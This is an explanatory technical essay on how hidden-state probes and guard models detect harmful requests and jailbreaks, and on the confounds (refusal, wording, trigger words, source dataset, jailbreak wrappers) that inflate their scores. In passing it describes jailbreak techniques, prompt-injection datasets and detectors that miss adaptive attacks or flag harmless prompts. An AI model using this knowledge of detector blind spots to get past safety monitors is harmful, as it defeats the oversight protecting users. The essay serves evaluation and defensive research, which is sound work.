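# Confounds in testing harmfulness probes and jailbreak detectors that read hidden states

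## How hidden-state detectors work and what they may be reading instead of harm

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon or attack a computer network. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Models also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Many developers therefore add a detector, a system that flags harmful text or jailbreaks. Some detectors are guard models, which are separate language models fine-tuned (trained further) to label prompts or responses as harmful or not from the text alone. A probe is a small classifier that needs much less computation because it uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while reading the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and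 colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes they built to detect requests that would help a cyber-attack. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Probes score close to perfectly when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found accuracies above 98% under those conditions in *False Sense of Security*, across the models and datasets they tried. The probe may be detecting a general notion of harm carried in the hidden states, or it may be detecting a confound, a property that goes with harmfulness in those datasets. A detector of either would score alike on them. A confound that a trained detector relies on is called a shortcut.

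### From a prompt to a vector

A language model cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model adds two things to each token's vector: information from the tokens before it (the attention step) and the output of a small network that works on that token alone (the MLP step, for multi-layer perceptron). In symbols,

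$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t),$$

where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state: the vector for token $t$ at layer $l$. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 640 of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, each one holds 4,096 numbers.

That is far more than a small classifier needs, so researchers choose a token and a layer. They usually choose the last token, because attention only runs backwards and a token in the middle of a prompt carries no information about the words after it. Chat software puts each message into a template of fixed markers that show the model where the user's text ends and the reply begins, so the probe can read either the last token of the user's own text or the last marker before the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue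 that hidden states group mostly by harmfulness at the end of the user's text and mostly by refusal at the final marker. One reason to expect refusal at the final marker is that the model computes the first word of its reply from the last layer's hidden state there.

Detectors differ in which tokens and layers they read. Kramár and colleagues average their simplest probe's score over every token, at a layer in the middle of the model. Wang and colleagues mostly use the last token at the last layer. On familiar data, the choice of layer made little difference to their probes, which in three models scored 94% to 98% on hidden states from the first layer and above 99% on those from the last. A first-layer state has had very little processing, so such high scores suggest that the task is easy on that data.

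### From a vector to a decision

A linear probe has one weight for every number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (0.5, 1, 2) and a constant of −0.4. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results and the constant gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The sigmoid function maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.65. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the prompt.

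To find the weights, researchers collect labeled prompts, run them through the model, store the hidden states and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model stays fixed. Only the labels refer to harm, so the probe can instead rely on any other property of the prompts that predicts the labels equally well.

Some detectors don't use a fitted classifier. Latent Guard, from Zhao and colleagues, separately averages the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, then flags a new prompt if its hidden state is closer in direction to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Other detectors are more elaborate. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trains a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters on the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B.

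Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four harmful prompts and flags one of the four harmless ones, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false-positive rate to zero, but the probe then catches only two harmful prompts. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the prompts, without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

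Developers care about the threshold because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false positives, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several jailbreak defences in combination, one probe at a fixed threshold flagged 1.8% of the prompts in its calibration set but 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark, a gap that harm cannot explain. At the same threshold, it flagged 15% of the harmless prompts in a set meant to provoke over-refusal.

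### Four things a detector may have to find

"Harmfulness detection" covers at least four different tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful responses, the model's decision to refuse (whether or not it should), and jailbreak attempts (whether or not they succeed). These differences affect labelling. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, labels inputs by whether they try to bypass safeguards to obtain unsafe content, and responses by whether they contain substantive help towards harm, so a refusal counts as harmless. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which describes a jailbreak defence, likewise labels a response harmful only if it materially assists the harmful request.

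A few cases show how the labels come apart.

| Case | Harmful request | Harmful response | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to build a bomb; the model declines | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same request inside a role-play story; the model explains | yes | yes | no | successful attempt |
| The same request inside the same story; the model declines | yes | no | yes | failed attempt |
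| A user asks how to kill a Python process; the model declines | no | no | yes | no |
| A user asks for a bread recipe inside the same story; the model answers | no | no | no | no |

Papers often train a probe on one kind of data and draw conclusions about another. Khatri and colleagues name adversarial prompt injection as the threat they address, describe attackers who use role-play and other jailbreak techniques, and list jailbreak detection among their keywords. One of their datasets, WildJailbreak, contains both plain prompts and jailbreaks, but they trained and tested on only the plain ones because their goal was "classifying prompt intent, not detecting adversarial jailbreak attacks". Their F1 score of 99.1% (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught) is therefore no evidence about jailbreaks. Another of their datasets, BeaverTails, labels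 question-answer pairs. They acknowledge that it evaluates the harmfulness of responses, yet they present the probe as a detector of harmful prompts.

A probe can detect plain harmful requests fairly well and still miss jailbreaks. The probe from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts produced by an adaptive attack.

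A detector may also be reading refusal instead of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues cite five papers from 2024 and 2025 as examples of work that treats the refusal direction, a pattern in the hidden states that controls whether the model declines, as the model's representation of harm. Their own Latent Guard does not fully avoid the problem. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that its training classes are harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that the model answered, so the labels for harmfulness and refusal match in every training example. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) is more careful than most. It reports a probe that transfers better to new datasets but explicitly does not claim that the probe reads harmfulness.

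### Five rival explanations

Refusal is the most obvious confound, because developers tie it to harmfulness on purpose. On AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, Zhao and colleagues measured refusal rates of 96%, 98% and 100% in three models. The usual harmless counterpart is Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that give a model little reason to refuse. Put the two together and "harmful" and "about to refuse" become almost the same label. Mishra and colleagues write a detector's score as a mixture,

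$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is a judgment of the request $x$, $P$ is the model's plan to refuse it and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Since $J$ and $P$ rise and fall together on ordinary data, no detection score on that data can recover $a$ and $b$. The difference matters in use. If $b$ dominates, anything that talks the model out of refusing also lowers the detector's score, so the detector goes quiet on just those harmful requests that the model is willing to answer.

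Register is the form and tone of a text, such as a question, command, tutorial or apology, apart from its content. Harmful benchmarks tend to ask for instructions in a few stock phrasings ("How to make a bomb"). The harmless examples in an experiment may be general instructions or trivia questions from a question-answering dataset, which are phrased quite differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that these differences, which they call "instructional patterns", are a large part of what probes learn. In datasets of responses, register is even more closely tied to the safety label, because so many of the safe responses are phrased as refusals.

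A detector may also be reading vocabulary. Harmful requests written for benchmarks usually contain words that name the harm, such as "bomb" or "kill", which seldom appear in everyday instructions. A detector can therefore separate many harmful prompts from harmless ones by these words alone. XSTest, a test suite for over-refusal, includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

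The source dataset is a broader confound. In the set-up that Wang and colleagues took from earlier work, an experimenter combines one malicious dataset with one benign dataset and holds back a fifth of the total for testing. Because the test prompts come from the same two sources as the training prompts, any difference between the sources (length, topic, spelling, punctuation, whether a person or a program wrote the text) separates both sets equally well. Datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts are scarce. Of the nine datasets with malicious prompts in *Prompted to Discriminate*, only four also had harmless ones, so the comparison across all nine used a shared pool of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* checks for this confound by running the probe on two harmless collections. Since neither contains harmful prompts, any AUROC above 0.5 is an effect of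 the source.

The last confound is the wrapper, the text that a jailbreak puts around a request. Harmless requests don't need a jailbreak, so collections of jailbreaks contain wrapped harmful requests alongside plain harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, tested three kinds of jailbreak (machine-optimised strings of characters after the request, persuasive rephrasing, and ready-made templates) and applied all of them to harmful requests. Training on such data can produce a detector that picks up elaborate framing instead of harm. The remedy is to put the same kind of wrapper around harmless requests too, as WildJailbreak does. Mishra and colleagues use 300 wrapped harmful prompts and 300 wrapped harmless ones from that dataset.

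These explanations overlap. Register and trigger words are among the ways two source datasets differ, and alarming words provoke refusals. Refusal is somewhat different because it depends on the model as well as the text, so two models can respond differently to the same prompt. In a successful jailbreak the model has not refused, so a detector that reads refusal should miss the prompt, while one that reads the wrapper should catch it.

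### How a refusal detector scores 98% on harmfulness

Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 harmful prompts and 10 of 500 harmless ones. A classifier whose only information about each prompt is whether the model refused it labels every refused prompt harmful. It classifies 980 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, which gives it 98% accuracy on "harmfulness", a 2% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.98 (with ties counting as half).

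A perfect detector of harm would score 100% on the same prompts. The two detectors differ only on the 20 prompts where the model misbehaved. If the experimenter holds out a random fifth of the prompts for testing, the test set will include about four of those 20, which is too few to tell the detectors apart. Latent Guard's recipe drops such prompts from training altogether, so refusal predicts the training labels perfectly.

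A crossed design removes the ambiguity about whether a detector is reading harm or refusal. The test set includes harmful prompts the model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, harmless prompts it refuses, and harmless prompts it answers, with, say, 100 of each.

| Cell | Refusal classifier | Perfect harm detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, answered | 0% | 100% |
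| Harmless, refused | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless, answered | 100% | 100% |
| All four | 50% | 100% |

The refusal classifier's overall accuracy falls from 98% to 50%, and it gets every example in the two mismatched cells wrong. Accuracy should be reported for each cell, because random guessing would also score 50% overall, but with 50% in every cell. A real probe that mixes both signals will score somewhere between the two columns.

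The mismatched cells are hard to fill well, because the harmless prompts that a model refuses mostly sound alarming, and the harmful prompts that it answers are often mildly worded or wrapped in a jailbreak. A detector of trigger words could therefore fail on the same cells as a detector of refusals. Crossing harm with refusal separates harm from refusal, but the other confounds remain unless the experimenter also matches the prompts on wording.

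### An older check: control tasks

Probes were research tools for years before anyone proposed them as safety devices. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to studies of word vectors in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to examine a neural network layer by layer. Researchers worried that a powerful enough probe could learn a task itself, so that high accuracy would not show that the network had organised the relevant information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training a probe to reproduce the random tags. They subtracted its accuracy from that of a probe trained on the real tags and called the difference selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2%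 on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so much of its success could have come from memorising words.

The method has had critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes it an odd yardstick for language, and Belinkov notes that it's unclear how to carry the idea over from single words to whole sentences. For harm detectors there is a more basic limitation. Random labels have no connection with harm, and none with refusal either. Give the 1,000 prompts of the example random labels and a probe will score about 50% on new prompts, whatever it had learned from the real ones. The refusal classifier then has a selectivity of about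 48 points, nearly as good as the 50 of a perfect harm detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That inference needs labels free of confounds. High selectivity shows that the hidden states contain something that predicts the labels, and refusal qualifies. (Nor does it show that the model uses the information, a separate limitation that Belinkov stresses for probes in general.)

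An experimenter can adapt the control to a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might succeed merely by detecting where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes from. Its control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before but removes any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes still beat the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. In the example, the experimenter would shuffle the harm labels separately within the 500 refused prompts and the 500 answered ones. The refusal classifier would score 98% both before and after the shuffle, a selectivity of zero. A perfect harm detector would beat the control by two points, all from the same 20 mismatched prompts, so the experimenter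 would still need to find more of them.

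## How well text statistics predict the same labels without the model

A simpler control than shuffling the labels is to train a classifier on the raw text of the prompts, without the language model, and compare its score with the probe's. The classifier uses the true labels and the same training and test split as the probe. If word counts predict the labels nearly as well as the hidden states do, a high probe score on that benchmark is no evidence that the model represents harmfulness.

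The features are usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words ("make" is a unigram, "make a" a bigram, "make a bomb" a trigram). Naive Bayes is a classifier that compares how often each n-gram occurs in harmful and in harmless training prompts, and combines the ratios as though n-grams occurred independently of one another:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})},$$

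where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the n-gram $w$ occurs in the prompt $x$. If "bomb" makes up one word in 500 in the harmful prompts and one in 50,000 in the harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 100.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights n-gram counts so that n-grams found in few texts get more weight than those found in most. Researchers usually feed these weighted counts to logistic regression, which learns one weight per n-gram, much as a linear probe learns one weight per number in the hidden state. These methods can't connect "bomb" with "explosive" unless the training prompts contain both.

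### Near-ties on familiar data

In the first of their three studies, Wang and colleagues paired seven collections of malicious prompts with collections of everyday instructions or factual questions, and trained naive Bayes on n-grams that appeared in at least two prompts. With unigrams and bigrams, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairings. The probes exceeded 98% on the same splits.

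They call these results comparable, which slightly overstates the similarity. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes five errors per hundred prompts, compared with two at 98%, and in the worst pairing the gap is at least 14 points. A simple explanation for the probes' lead is that hidden states tend to place related words near each other. A probe that had learned only alarming vocabulary would therefore still recognise alarming words missing from its training set, while naive Bayes would not.

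The probe's lead over a text classifier also depends on how many labels the classifier is trained on. A classifier that uses word counts can only learn from words in its training prompts, so if it is trained on a few dozen prompts, it will miss much of the test set's vocabulary, and a probe trained on thousands will look better by comparison than it should. For a fair baseline, the text classifier needs to be trained on all the labels used to train the probe.

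### What a tie can prove

Wang and colleagues reason that a probe that captured harmfulness should clearly outperform such crude statistics. But these datasets can't show a clear advantage, because when word counts score 97%, even a perfect detector of harm can score at most three points higher.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, put the problem in terms of information. Their hypothesis is that

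$$I(a(x);\,Y \mid S(x)) > 0,$$

meaning that the hidden state $a(x)$ carries information about the label $Y$ beyond what the surface of the text, $S(x)$, already provides. By surface they mean vocabulary, sentiment and length. (If $S$ were the entire text, the quantity would always be zero, since the model computes the hidden state from the text.) If the surface nearly determines the label, almost no information is left for the hidden state to add, and no score on that dataset can support the hypothesis or count against it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, applies the same logic: once a simple word-count model nearly solves a benchmark, nobody can credit high scores on it to sophisticated inference. That conclusion is about the benchmark. It leaves open how any particular classifier got its score.

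Take 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and suppose that 480 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones contain an alarming word. Flagging every prompt with such a word gives 35 errors, an accuracy of 96.5%. A probe that also makes 35 errors has the same accuracy, whether or not it makes them on the same prompts. If the prompts are the same, that is strong evidence that the probe relies on the words or on something that goes with them. If they are 35 other prompts, the probe is right wherever flagging the words gives the wrong answer, so it can't be relying on the words alone. As with refusal, the two explanations can be told apart only by using prompts on which they predict different answers.

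Sadhu and colleagues found that a text classifier matched their hidden-state detector on average. They study detectors of rule violations, such as a company keeping personal data for too long, and also test them on harm datasets. Their own detector averages the hidden states of compliant texts and of violating texts, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new text by how far it lies along that difference. They built it from ten datasets, tested it on an eleventh, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. The mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a TF-IDF classifier put through the same procedure, but the two methods' scores differed much more on individual datasets.

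| Dataset left out | Hidden-state detector | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance (regulatory cases) | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| TRIDENT-law (regulatory questions in law) | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Mean of all eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The hidden-state detector scores higher on five datasets, and TF-IDF scores higher on six. Two classifiers that relied on the same features would be unlikely to differ by 0.26 in one direction and 0.32 in the other, so these two behave differently here despite their exact tie.

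A TF-IDF classifier trained and tested within OmniCompliance reaches 0.896, even though Sadhu and colleagues deleted the field that stated each case's outcome (a fine, for instance). This makes it hard to accept their explanation that the hidden-state detector wins on OmniCompliance because the test's design removes lexical shortcuts. Words still predict the label, but they are different words from the ones that predict it in the other ten datasets. The detector's score of 0.783 shows that it can transfer something across a change of vocabulary, which is a real advantage over word counts, but doesn't show what transfers.

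One possible confound is negative sentiment. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a sentiment direction fitted on movie reviews. It averaged 0.914 over OmniCompliance's 20 domains, above TF-IDF and not far below the 0.952 of their own detector when fitted within each domain. Their detector beat the strongest simple baseline by a statistically reliable margin in 11 domains, one fewer than the minimum they had set before running any experiments.

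*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a reporting rule. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and the majority baseline, which gives every item the commoner label. The quantity to report is

$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{probe peak} - \text{strongest baseline},$$

in percentage points. The majority baseline matters when the classes are unequal, because on a set that is 90% harmless, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. The word "peak" calls for some care. A probe tried at every layer gets many chances to look good, and Sadhu and colleagues measured how much that can be worth. They put random directions through the same search as their detector, and these scored 0.714 within OmniCompliance, well above the 0.5 that one would naively call chance.

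### Which words carry the label

Listing a word-count classifier's largest weights also shows which cues a dataset offers. Luo and Gowda (2026) did this for responses in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They gave small models the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful and harmless behaviours, sampled several answers to each, and trained a TF-IDF detector to identify the successful jailbreaks.

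None of the 50 features that counted most towards "jailbroken" referred to a harm. About a third were phrases common in tutorials, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The features that counted towards "safe" included "unfortunately" and "can not", but also "therefore" and "references". Another heavily weighted feature, "url_0", was left over from data processing. One false positive was a refusal followed by a list of helpful resources. Luo and Gowda conclude that the detector classifies style, and that successful jailbreaks are written in the style of instructions.

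The evidence for this is thin. The detector's AUROC was 0.702 on one model's responses and 0.670 on another's, so it had not learned any version of the task well. Only three of the first model's 16 successful jailbreaks contained one of four typical tutorial phrases, as did one of the second model's four. Since most positive cases lack these phrases, the large weights on them may be due in large part to chance. Automatic judges also assigned the labels, and one checked for "harmful or instruction-like behaviour", so some of the link between tutorials and jailbreaks may come from the labelling itself. The list is still useful for forming hypotheses about what a probe on the same responses might pick up.

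### Prompts whose wording misleads

A more decisive test uses items whose wording points to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built such a set for a task unrelated to harm. Their probes predict whether a query requires each of three things from an AI system: outside information, computation or reasoning beyond a lookup, and a change to something in the world (booking a flight, for example, rather than finding one).

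On an ordinary test set of 920 queries, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. Three text baselines trained on the same 1,600 queries scored 83% to 86%. Two counted n-grams, and the third used E5, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. The probe's lead of 8 to 11 points could still come from capturing vocabulary better.

The misleading set has 220 queries, each worded to suggest the wrong label on one axis. One sounds like a request for live inventory data because it mentions a report titled "Current Stock", but it already includes the requested number. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended answers and removed ambiguous ones.

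| Accuracy on the misleading queries | Llama probe | Text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 72.7% | 55.8–64.9% |
| Computation or reasoning | 67.1% | 44.3–55.7% |
| Change in the world | 97.3% | 75.3–79.5% |
| Targeted axis, all 220 queries | 79.1% | 61.8–62.3% |
| All three labels right | 60.5% | 35.9–38.6% |

On the computation axis, both n-gram classifiers did worse than chance, as one would expect if the wording pointed to the wrong label. The probe's lead on all three labels grew to between 22 and 25 points, and the probes on three other models showed a similar pattern. This rules out the probes being just n-gram classifiers. Wording still affects them, though, as the Llama probe's accuracy on all three labels fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. Choo and colleagues present the set as a targeted stress test. Language models both wrote and screened the queries, so the set may miss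 kinds of misleading wording that people would produce.

A stricter control is to build the dataset so that the text baseline scores at chance. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. Scenario A violates the first rule and complies with the second, while scenario B does the reverse. Every rule and every scenario therefore appears once with each label, and TF-IDF scores an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Their hidden-state detector, which had done well on ordinary cases, scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe they trained directly on the crossed cases reached 0.670, so the hidden states contain a weak signal about how rule and scenario combine, which the original detector did not pick up. The task is solvable, since a language model allowed to reason step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases.

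The XSTest dataset pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this dataset for four base models (models that have not yet had chat training) and always tested them on a type of prompt left out of training along with its harmful counterpart. The probes beat the best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. The hidden states evidently contain information about harmfulness that these text statistics miss.

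Whether the usual probes use it is less clear. In XSTest the alarming words occur in both classes, so they predict the label poorly in both training and testing. In AdvBench and Alpaca the words do predict the label, so a probe trained on those datasets is likely to rely on them. The result therefore shows what a probe can learn from suitable training data, which Wang and colleagues' probes did not have.

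Even the XSTest probes did well partly because of the test set. Tsatsos also ran them on 2,474 other prompts, which combined harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. On these, the probes' lead over the text classifier ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Tsatsos takes this as a sign that they partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds.

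## Tests on datasets the detector has never seen

A random split puts prompts from every source dataset into both the training set and the test set. This matters most when a source contains only one class, because a probe can then get the label by recognising the source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security firm Zenity, Fomin (2026) measured how much probe performance drops when the test dataset is left out of training.

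The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The "malicious" label covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in text, such as an email, that a model processes for someone) and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin merged two password datasets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless and six are mixed.

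Mosscap is a collection of about 10,000 attempts to extract a password. They all use the same system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), which contains the password and tells the model not to reveal it. A probe that recognises this system prompt can label all of Mosscap correctly, whatever the user asks. The messages in the Enron collection of office emails also share one label, since they all count as harmless.

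By a rough calculation from Fomin's counts, a classifier that identified every prompt's dataset and scored the prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97. Guessing the more common label in each dataset would be right for about 90% of prompts. In practice, a logistic regression on final-layer hidden states identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

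### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage because the probe tested on each dataset was trained only on the others. Sadhu and colleagues used this method for their compliance detector.

Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer hidden state at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, where random fifths of the data take turns as the test set, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. This means a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs with random splits and 8.8% on unseen datasets. For three other models, the gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

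| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on Mosscap was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not. On Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are harmless and the rest are jailbreaks or injected instructions, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On SafeGuard, another mixed collection, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of it. Results also varied by model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, without having trained on it, while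 the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap. Fomin repeated the comparison on five mixed datasets, where the source of an example doesn't determine its label, and still found a gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. These appear to be points of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUROC. A sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, would have raised the figure to 41.1, but Fomin excluded it because 95% of it is malicious.

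The gap could also come from a lack of related training data rather than from shortcuts. Leaving out Mosscap removes nearly every training example of someone trying to extract a password, so the probe has to generalise from bomb recipes and doctored emails to a kind of misuse almost absent from its training data. A probe that had learned real features of harm, but only for the kinds it was trained on, would lose accuracy here too. The results for plain harmful requests suggest that related training data helps a great deal. The probe caught 71% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench when only one of the two sets was left out at a time, but 45% when both were left out together.

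### Which features depend on a single dataset

To see what the probes rely on, Fomin also trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which the individual numbers in a hidden state rarely do. The datasets were even easier to tell apart using these features, and a classifier identified the correct one for 96.6% of prompts.

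A linear probe gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Retraining it without dataset $i$ gives a new weight, $w_j^{(-i)}$. Fomin defines the feature's retention as the smallest share of its weight that survives any single removal:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on three datasets. Its weight is 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.8 without the second, and 0.3 without the third. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. The retention is the smallest of these, 0.15, because most of the feature's weight depends on the third dataset. Another feature starts at 1.0 and has weights of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 after the same removals, so its retention is 0.8. A negative retention means the weight changes sign when a dataset is removed, so a feature that had counted towards "malicious" now counts towards "harmless", or the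 reverse.

Fomin treats features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Checking only whether features fire more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones would have missed some shortcuts. Six of the 14 on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, and one of these kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was removed.

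Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be relevant to harm. A feature for password extraction would depend on Mosscap even if it were a reliable sign of misuse. The measure also takes the minimum over all removals, so adding datasets to a benchmark gives every feature more chances to fail.

The shortcuts don't seem to account for the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause it. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carry much the same information.

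Standard remedies didn't close it either. Fomin tried seven and measured how each changed accuracy on the datasets left out:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
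| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Deleting the 16 directions is the most informative of these. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify datasets also carry information that helps detect attacks. Deleting them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin interprets this as a partial overlap between dataset identity and safety, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Some overlap is expected when each kind of attack comes mostly from one dataset, because removing information about the dataset then also removes information about the attack.

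### Training on one source of harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues ran a harder version of the test, training each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The harmless dataset was always Alpaca, and the harmful one was either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on Dolly, a harmless dataset, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely harmful. The ranges below cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

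| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar sources | Dolly prompts passed as harmless | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

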